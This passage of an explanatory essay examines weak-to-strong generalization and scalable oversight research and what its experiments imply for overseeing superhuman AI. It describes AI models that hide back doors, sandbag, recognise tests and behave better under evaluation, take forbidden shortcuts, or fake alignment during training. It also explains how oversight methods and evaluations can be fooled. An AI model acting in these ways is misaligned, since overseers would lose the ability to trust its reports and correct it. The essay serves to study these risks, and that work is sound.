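They also tested two conditions that an overseer is likely to face. In the first, almost all the training examples were of one kind, as they would be if most of the code under review were safe. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, and the researchers scored them by how often a random safe sequence outranked a random malicious one. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 75%. A classifier trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model,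 but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

In the other, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no factual answer, hoping the methods would produce high confidence only for the maths. None of the unsupervised methods did this reliably, and neither did methods trained on easy, labelled examples. An overseer would therefore have trouble using a model's confidence to tell its factual knowledge from its opinions.

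Canavan and colleagues tried combining several methods, and also tried adding easy labelled examples to unsupervised training. Both helped in some cases but not reliably. They tested a method that needs less compute than ICM, and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate, but not ICM itself. They also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong training. Their results are a reason for caution about ICM, but they don't show that it fails. The same caution applies to the consistency-based method that AI agents found in Anthropic's 2026 search.

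Weak labels would help here only if they agreed with the truth more often than with the irrelevant concept, but human supervisors might also trust the character's opinion.

### Could models trained by reinforcement learning provide a test?

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for correct answers without showing it how a person would reach them. A skill learned this way might be closer to superhuman knowledge than one learned from text. The experiments above do not test such a skill in a language model. Wen and colleagues used pretrained models without reinforcement learning in almost all their experiments, and the DINO models are image models trained on photographs.

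Even extensive reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily give a model skills it lacked after pretraining. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which pretrained models solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions when both had enough attempts at each problem. For example, a model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already solve the problem. The study's result may not hold for models trained since.

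A direct test would therefore start with a skill that the pretrained model does not show even after many attempts. Researchers could invent a board game with rules unlike those of any existing game and use reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model to play it, with a program determining the winner. Another copy could learn the game by reading commentary from strong players. Both copies would then train on a weak supervisor's labels of which side is ahead in various positions.

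If the two copies had the same strong ceiling but the one trained on the commentary reached a much higher PGR, pretraining leakage would be a likely explanation. The researchers would also have to check that correct labels were eliciting the self-taught copy's existing knowledge rather than teaching it to judge positions from scratch. They could also test imitation saliency by repeating the experiment with labels from human beginners and from an equally accurate small model.

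## What if the strong model does not cooperate?

The student models in weak-to-strong experiments have no incentive to answer wrongly, so their errors come from limited ability or from imitating their supervisor. A superhuman AI might also give wrong answers on purpose, and a high PGR is little evidence of how well oversight would work in that case.

### Three ways to give the same wrong answer

Suppose a person and three AI models all label a program safe, but it contains a hidden back door. The first model didn't detect the back door. The second detected it, but learned from people's labels to answer as a person would. The third detected it and calls the program safe so that someone will run it.

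The three models' answers look identical, but the remedies differ. The first model needs more knowledge, and the second needs better elicitation. The third already knows what the supervisor wants and can supply it whenever that suits its goal, so its good answers during training are weak evidence of what it will do later.

The standard experiment tests the second kind of student. Questions that the model cannot answer at all lower both the student's score and the ceiling, so they have little effect on PGR. In their plan, Burns and colleagues exclude the third kind by assuming that base models will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so no reason to fake good behaviour.

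If that assumption failed, PGR could be misleading. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model could score 90%, but it limits itself to 70% whatever labels it is trained on. The student and the ceiling model would then both score 70%, giving a PGR of 1. If the ceiling were the model's real ability of 90%, PGR would be one third.

The assumption looks reasonable for base models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he once gave a 5–10% chance to catastrophic misalignment arising from pretraining alone, and now gives it 1–5%. But developers train their models much further before releasing them, which can give a model reasons to misreport. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models answer harmful requests with replies that sound harmful but are subtly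 wrong, and so harmless in practice. More capable models did this better. Most people would approve of the aim, but a safety test that counted these replies as harmful would misjudge the model.

### Is it an alignment technique at all?

Some researchers doubt that weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique. It began as an analogy for testing oversight methods, yet the 2023 paper also lists "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" beside RLHF as tools for aligning a real model. The sceptics suspect that, without the analogy, there is only the hope that a capable model will generalize well from faulty labels. They also ask why anyone would need a weaker labeller if the strong model isn't deceptive, since people could use the strong model's own labels. If it is deceptive, experiments on passive students don't show that weak labels would help.

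The first complaint is partly about terminology. The confidence loss, for example, is a definite procedure that a developer could apply to human labels. The question about the labeller does not account for the second kind of student, which is not deceptive but may still answer as a person would. Internal coherence maximization roughly amounts to using the strong model's own labels, and it failed when the model had no ready concept of what people wanted. The objection about deceptive models is still valid.

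The best reply accepts that point and requires less of the student. Burns and colleagues list judgements that developers might want to elicit: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a model has followed an instruction, and whether code contains a back door. A model that only makes such judgements need not pursue goals in the world. Developers could use it as a reward model to train a different AI or, if it were too fragile for that, query it manually.

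Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, suggests a further use in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Developers would train their main model with a scalable oversight method, then evaluate it with a reward model trained on human labels with the best weak-to-strong technique. An honest evaluator would be useful even if nobody had tested the main model's goals, because it would judge the model's actions. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* has moved the experiments closer to this kind of judgement.

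This reply works only if the evaluator has no stake of its own, which is more plausible if it starts from a base model. An evaluator with no stake could still be inaccurate. Leike concedes that applying it where people have no ground truth takes a "leap of faith on generalization", and training the other model against it could exploit the evaluator's errors even if that model doesn't intend to.

### Behaving well where the supervisor can see

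*Super(ficial)-alignment*, the study of conflicting training signals described earlier, comes closest to examining whether a student misbehaves selectively. Its deception score is the share of failures caused by the conflict that occurred where only the strong model knew the answer. In the reward-modelling experiments, this score was around 0.2 or higher. The paper treats any score above zero as deception, because a student should give up what it is unsure of before it gives up what only it knows.

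As noted earlier, the second signal can more easily outweigh the labels of an unsure supervisor, and the training formula shows how. In the harmful version, the second signal acts only on cases where the student already prefers the harmful reply. If *w* is the probability that the supervisor gives to the harmless reply, and *s* is the student's, training on such a case minimises

CE(s, w) + 0.5·CE(s, 0)

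which is smallest at s = w/1.5. If the supervisor is 90% sure, the student heads for 0.6, which takes it over to the harmless side, where the second signal switches off. If the supervisor is 60% sure, the student settles at 0.4 and stays on the harmful side. The dividing line is a *w* of 0.75, which is also the confidence at which the study counts the supervisor as knowing the answer. A student with no notion of its supervisor would therefore tend to get stuck in just the cases that the study counts as unknown to the supervisor.

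That calculation covers single training examples in one version of the experiment, but the study measured its scores on new cases. The pattern also appeared when the second signal favoured helpfulness, and when the student saw only which reply the supervisor preferred, without a probability. Keeping only the supervisor's correct and confident labels did not remove it. The researchers suggest that the student may infer the supervisor's weak areas from which examples remain. It may simply be that this filtering leaves too few examples of harmlessness in those areas to counteract the other signal.

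"Deception" is too strong a word for these results. Deceiving a supervisor means trying to give it a false belief, but this supervisor labels the data once and never sees the student's work. The researchers also supplied the competing goal themselves. When they compared students trained only on weak labels with ceiling models, they found a similar pattern, but they acknowledge that they could not separate deception from the effect of wrong labels. A better test would keep the training data fixed and vary only whether the student had reason to expect its work to be checked.

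The failures would still mislead an overseer. Suppose the overseer can judge 80 of a student's 100 answers, and the student fails on 2 of those and on 10 of the other 20. The overseer sees a failure rate of 2.5%, while the true rate is 12%.

### Giving the model a reason to cheat

When an oversight method succeeds with a passive model, the method may be sound, or the model may never have come across the supervisor's weak spot. Suppose an output that fools the supervisor turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts. In a training run of 5,000 attempts, there is a 61% chance that it never appears, in which case the experiment will look like a success. A model that had identified the weak spot and was aiming to exploit it would produce such an output on its first attempt.

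Researchers have therefore tried sandwiching with a model that has an incentive to fool its overseer. They used a simple word game, in which a program could calculate the correct score, and gave the overseer deliberate flaws, such as skipping some of the checks. If *O* is the flawed overseer's score and *C* the correct one, the model's reward was in essence

O + a·(O − C)

When *a* is 0, this is ordinary training. Suppose the overseer gives two answers a score of 3, but one deserves a 3 and the other a 1. Ordinary training rewards them equally. When *a* is 0.5, the first answer gets a reward of 3 and the second gets a reward of 4.

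Raising *a* shows how much pressure an oversight method can withstand. With a flawed overseer and no assistance, even a moderate incentive made true performance fall while the overseer's score barely changed. Making the model state its claims, or adding a critic, fully compensated for some of the overseer's flaws but did not help with others, such as biased comparisons.

A method that fails this kind of test is clearly fragile, but passing is weaker evidence that a method is robust. The model still found its tricks by trial and error during training, so a method that passes has resisted only those tricks. Researchers also need to know the correct score to create the incentive, so they can use it only in an analogue.

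A model might also underperform on purpose while its work still looks acceptable. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that training under weak supervision can recover the lost performance, provided that the model cannot tell training from deployment.

### Recognising a test

That condition is becoming harder to meet. A test is informative about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and a model that recognises the test may not. Suppose one model in ten is strategic. Well-behaved models pass every test, while a strategic one passes every test it recognises and a tenth of those it doesn't. If it never recognises a test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is strategic from 10% to about 1%. If it recognises 70% of tests, a pass lowers the chance only to about 7.5%, and if it recognises them all, the chance stays at 10%.

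Models already commonly recognise when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. OpenAI says this ability grows with each generation of models.

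Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the test than in real use. The test measured whether they respected warnings, but in some attempts the model guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its data, and presumably treated the warnings as an attack. Those attempts succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% when the model guessed the purpose correctly. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result shows that recognising a test can distort the score in either direction.

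In another case, telling a model that it was being tested made it look better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment.

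Counting how often a model mentions a test may miss much of its awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models. In each one, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could partly separate test prompts from ordinary conversation, yet at least 93.9% of the model's replies gave no sign of awareness. The classifier may have been detecting differences in style, since the two sets of prompts came from different sources. But the paper found almost no relation between the classifier's score for a prompt and what the model said in reply, so a model not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

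One possible remedy is to change those activations directly. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* added a fixed adjustment to them during a test, which suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and made it behave as it did in deployment. The researchers could confirm this because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests, so they already knew how it behaved in deployment.

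### Why the difficulty may grow with capability

Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, but he gives several reasons for not extrapolating from them. One is that people can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, which they won't be able to do once the work becomes too complicated to follow. Leike likewise says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

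Hubinger also expects misaligned models to become better at hiding their misalignment. Those found so far were easy to identify because they usually wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning and misbehaved in invented scenarios, though easy cases are also the ones researchers are most likely to find. He argues that capability changes which characters a model can usefully play. A weak model plays a superintelligent AI poorly, so reinforcement learning doesn't favour that character. A stronger model plays it better, and if the character it settles on is misaligned, that character may be much subtler than the scheming machines of fiction.

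In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger's greatest worry is still reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, though he says developers had done little of it by late 2025. These tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and enough training on them might produce a model that pursues its own goals over months. Such a model would have reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals, which would leave training with nothing to correct. About two years before the paper, Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. These are one researcher's forecasts, and his fear about pretraining has mostly not come true. The prediction with the most support since then is that models would get better at recognising tests.

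Hubinger proposes practising on "model organisms", models into which researchers have deliberately built a fault. Because experimenters know the model's motives, they can see whether an oversight method finds the fault or merely hides it. But a fault that researchers planted in a short training run may be easier to find or remove than a goal that developed over a long one.

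## What do researchers who disagree infer from these experiments?

Researchers disagree about how much any analogue, including a model with a planted fault, can reveal about superhuman AI. They mostly accept each other's measurements but draw different conclusions from them, because the same result can support a modest claim about two language models or a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. The more ambitious conclusions need premises that the experiment can't establish.

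### What each conclusion assumes

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The effect exists: a model can outperform the supervisor that trained it | The experimenters measured it correctly |
| Method A beats method B on superhuman AI too | Whatever gives A its advantage is also present there, and nothing else tips the balance towards B |
| A method that fails on the analogue will fail on the target | The analogue is no harder than the target in the respect that made the method fail |
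| A method that works on the analogue will work on the target | Everything the success depended on is present in the target, and the target adds no new way to fail |
| A trend will continue | Whatever drives the trend keeps working in the same way all the way to the target |

Researchers can claim that the effect exists without assuming anything about superhuman AI, and replications support the claim. Rankings of methods seem less secure because they have already changed between analogues. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, but did slightly worse when the gap was narrow. Still, a flaw in an analogue might affect both methods equally, which would leave their ranking unchanged.

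The philosopher Mary Hesse's work in the 1960s on models in science offers a way to sort the premises. When physicists compare a gas to a box of billiard balls, the positive analogy consists of the properties the two share, such as motion and impact. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour. The neutral analogy consists of everything not yet assigned to either group, which is where the comparison might predict something new.

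Weak-to-strong training resembles overseeing a superhuman model in some ways, such as having a supervisor who makes mistakes and a student who knows things the supervisor doesn't. One difference is that the experimenter has an answer key. Much of what people argue about is whether other features of the experiments would carry over, including how much imitation saliency and pretraining leakage would matter in a superhuman model. Optimists and pessimists can agree on every measurement and still guess differently about these.

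In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel, another philosopher, describes a difficulty with settling such questions. Researchers have to know how a target works to know that an analogue is a good guide to it, but if they already knew how the target works, they would hardly need the analogue. Steel proposes comparing the two only at the stages where they are likely to differ. For example, toxicologists can investigate whether a substance that causes cancer in rats will do so in people by comparing how the two species break it down, without waiting for people to fall ill.

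Researchers could do something similar here by measuring how well current models predict human raters' mistakes, one stage where the analogue and the target probably differ. But unlike toxicologists, who have human tissue to examine, they have no superhuman AI to study.

### How far should a pass move anyone?

Suppose a researcher gives a method an even chance of working on superhuman AI, then tests it on an analogue. If the method would work on the target, it has a 90% chance of passing. If it wouldn't, it still has a 70% chance, because the analogue leaves out some of what makes the target difficult. These numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence behaves. By Bayes' rule,

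P(works | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

P(works | fail) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

Passing the test raises the estimated chance that a method would work on the target by 6 points, and failing lowers it by 25. A pass changes the estimate less because most methods pass whether or not they would work on the target. A failure is three times as likely for a method that wouldn't work as for one that would.

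Other analogues give different numbers, again starting from 50%:

| Analogue | Chance of passing if the method would work on the target | Chance of passing if it wouldn't | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than the target | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Closer to the target | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Harder than the target | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| Unable to tell the difference | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

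A method's success or failure in an experiment is more informative when the experiment more closely resembles overseeing superhuman AI, because more of the methods that would fail there also fail in the experiment. Using a supervisor whose mistakes the student can easily copy might make the resemblance closer in this respect.

If the analogue is harder than the target, many good methods also fail on it, so a failure lowers the estimate only to 43%. Debate experiments with very weak judges are a plausible example. Debate made Gemma 7B less accurate, but a competent person can follow arguments that Gemma 7B can't, so the result is only weak evidence against debate with human judges.

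Repeating a test helps less than it seems to, because weak-to-strong experiments resemble one another. Ten independent passes on the easy analogue would raise the estimate from 50% to over 92%, but if a method passes all ten because students have trouble copying small models' mistakes, the last nine add very little. Searching for a method that passes also weakens the evidence, as when AI agents submitted method after method to Anthropic's scoring server. If the search raised a bad method's chance of passing from 70% to 85%, a pass would raise the estimate only from 50% to 51%.

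People also start from different estimates. After one pass on the easy analogue, someone who started at 5% moves to about 6%, and someone who started at 90% moves to 92%. They could agree about every detail of the experiment and still be about 85 points apart.

### A proof of concept, and a warning

Burns and colleagues draw mostly modest conclusions from their own work. They call their methods proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them, since none worked consistently in every setting. They are encouraged that the effect is widespread and that the problem has become easier to study. They also mention that a way to align GPT-4 with weak supervision would be convenient for aligning GPT-4 itself, a benefit that doesn't depend on extrapolating to superhuman models.

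The most ambitious conclusion in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is that naive RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The evidence is that plain fine-tuning on weak labels left much of the performance gap open. This inference holds only if the experiment is no harder than the real problem. Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage both support that premise, since each would make the experiment easier than the real problem.

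The premise is weaker for reward modelling. People know their own preferences, but a small model has to guess them, so on matters of taste, supervision may be harder in the experiments than it would be for people overseeing a superhuman model. People have no such advantage in judging whether a long program contains a back door, so the warning is more convincing for that task.

### Does the first step have to reach superhuman AI?

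Jan Leike wants to avoid going from overseeing current models to overseeing superhuman ones in a single step. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team. An interview with Leike, AXRP episode *24* (2023), describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. The team has since disbanded, and Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

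Leike still holds to the central idea. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that people only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

This changes the target from a superintelligence to a human-level researcher. Today's models are much closer to that level, so experiments on them should be better evidence about such a researcher than about a superintelligence. In the table above, this change moves from the first row towards the second.

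Leike's optimism also rests on evidence outside capability-gap experiments. Anthropic has an AI auditor try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and another model grades what happens. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned in September 2025 than Sonnet 4 had been in May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November.

The plan needs two things to go right. If developers had a 75% chance of building a researcher they could trust, and that researcher then had a 60% chance of solving the harder problem, the plan would have a 45% chance of succeeding. On the second, Leike argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level researcher could too. That seems right about ability, but until a superintelligence existed, the researcher could test its solution only on analogues. It might design better analogues than people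 have, but it would still face the problem Steel describes.

Researchers also differ somewhat over what counts as measurable. Leike lists scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where researchers can already measure progress, using PGR, which makes them candidates for automation. Anthropic puts scalable oversight among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in explaining why its automated researchers worked on other failures that have public benchmarks. Both descriptions are fair, because PGR measures success on the analogue, and an automated researcher can raise it without anyone learning whether the method would work on the target.

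Leike concedes that "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear way to score an answer, are a weak point. Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025 but made little progress, and Leike doesn't really know why. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning. He suggests working around poor research judgement by having models try many ideas, then replicate the most interesting results many times.

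A reader's comment on the post explains that replication might not be enough because human science corrects itself partly through different groups making different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the whole field could share a mistake that nobody was in a position to notice. The reader adds that a model exercises judgement whenever it decides what to plot or which pattern to mention, so people couldn't check its judgement by reviewing a few separate decisions.

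The shared-error measurements described earlier support this objection. At the correlation found among nine model judges, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. Copies of a single model would presumably do worse, since replication can rule out a lucky result but not a mistake that every copy makes.

One answer is that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can correct shared errors as they find them. This is reasonable while the research stays at a human level, but it means the plan depends on people recognising when the research has moved beyond that level.

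### Can each generation control the next?

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reach the much more ambitious conclusion that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this process seems able to continue indefinitely. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical response, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. In a debate with Liron Shapira, Pope said, "I honestly think alignment has been basically solved."

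The argument is structured like a proof by induction, and nested oversight experiments test it in the lab. It works only if the handover succeeds at every level, including the level where models overtake people, and all the successes so far have been below that level.

Critics of the essay reply that they too had expected developers to get subhuman systems to oversee one another, so those successes don't change their estimate for superhuman ones. As the last row of the table shows, a pass leaves the estimate at 50% if the method was equally likely to pass whether or not it would work above human level.

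The reply is sound, but if the results can't be evidence against the critics' view, they can't support it either. The critics therefore need some other reason to expect that oversight will fail at about the human level. They usually argue that people will no longer be able to foresee the consequences of a superhuman system's plans, and that a capable system could earn high rewards in training whatever its goals were. Hubinger gives similar reasons for not extrapolating from current models.

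Besides citing the record of past generations, Pope and Belrose point out that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, reset its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with a child or an employee. Belrose has said that the argument requires only that developers keep this kind of access, not that future AI resemble a language model.

This is a better basis for extrapolation than a trend, because it rests on a mechanism that could still operate in superhuman AI. But people with access to a model's weights still need to know which way to change them. Training needs a signal that separates good behaviour from bad, and if people can't supply a reliable one, the optimiser will adjust the model just as precisely towards the wrong behaviour. The argument from access is therefore incomplete without an answer to the oversight problem.

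The induction works if each generation of AI can make sure that its successor is well aligned, but it may fail if each can only get useful work out of its successor while preventing it from causing a catastrophe. For example, every AI smarter than people might cooperate until it was doing tasks too hard for anyone to check, and then stop, in which case every handover before that point would look like a success.

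Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* suggests that failure could be more gradual, with each generation passing its blind spots on to the next. Over several generations, an instruction to check work carefully might become an instruction to make work look carefully checked. In the same article, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, says good behaviour in chatbots and limited assistants is "very little evidence" about systems that are much more capable and independent.

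According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. For example, if a new model fails half as often as its predecessor but each failure does three times the damage, the expected damage rises by half.

### What Yudkowsky and Irving disagree about

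Geoffrey Irving helped invent debate as an oversight method and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. Like the critics, he distrusts extrapolation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expects a "phase shift" between human level and superintelligence, and that all the AI companies' data come from before that shift.

Irving traces his doubts partly to Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The researchers had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did so fairly well. They then taught it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. Irving allows that more capable models may generalize better, but he thinks developers are relying on this too heavily. He says he had the same disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked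 at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about superintelligence, at a conference. They began by listing their disagreements. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI (superalignment) to be beyond the reach of "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

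Irving and Yudkowsky agree that scalable oversight is not ready. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove that any of the protocols in use would work reliably, even in a toy mathematical model of a superintelligent system. But he thinks institutions like his own could make enough progress to matter, while Yudkowsky's expectation implies that they probably couldn't. An experiment on today's models has little bearing on this disagreement, which is about how many obstacles remain and how hard they are.

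Irving builds experiments around a single obstacle that he expects to matter above human level, such as the obfuscated-arguments problem. Beth Barnes ran debates at OpenAI in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. She fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win before she reached obfuscated arguments, which she couldn't fix.

There is good reason to think this failure would carry over to superhuman AI, even though only people took part. It can happen to any debaters of limited ability when an argument's flaw is too hard for them to find, and Irving points out that a superintelligence would have limits too.

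Successes in current debate experiments carry over less well, for a related reason. Irving says today's models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, whereas people can go on for hours. Short exchanges leave little room for an obfuscated argument to develop. He has also complained that experiments since Barnes's have been too underpowered to detect such arguments. A protocol vulnerable to obfuscation could therefore easily pass these experiments.

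Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectation could accept all of this without changing their mind. If superhuman oversight involved ten independent obstacles, and research had a 90% chance of overcoming each, it would have only about a 35% chance of overcoming all ten. Experiments designed around known obstacles also can't show how many unknown ones are left. Researchers can at least use Irving's method to find some of them early, as Barnes did.

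The consequences of being wrong matter as well as the odds. Reed, who interviewed Irving, summarises an asymmetry between the two kinds of research. When an experiment in capabilities produces a weak model, the developers notice and try again, but a serious enough failure of alignment may be irreversible. If success would bring a benefit *B* and failure a harm *C*, relying on a method is worthwhile only when its chance of working exceeds

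C / (B + C)

When the harm equals the benefit, the 56% chance in the first row of the table is enough. When the harm is 99 times the benefit, the method needs a chance of working above 99%. A single test that good methods pass 90% of the time could raise the chance from 50% to that level only if it stopped more than 99% of the methods that would fail on the target. Irving thinks the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, and he wants AI development to slow down now.
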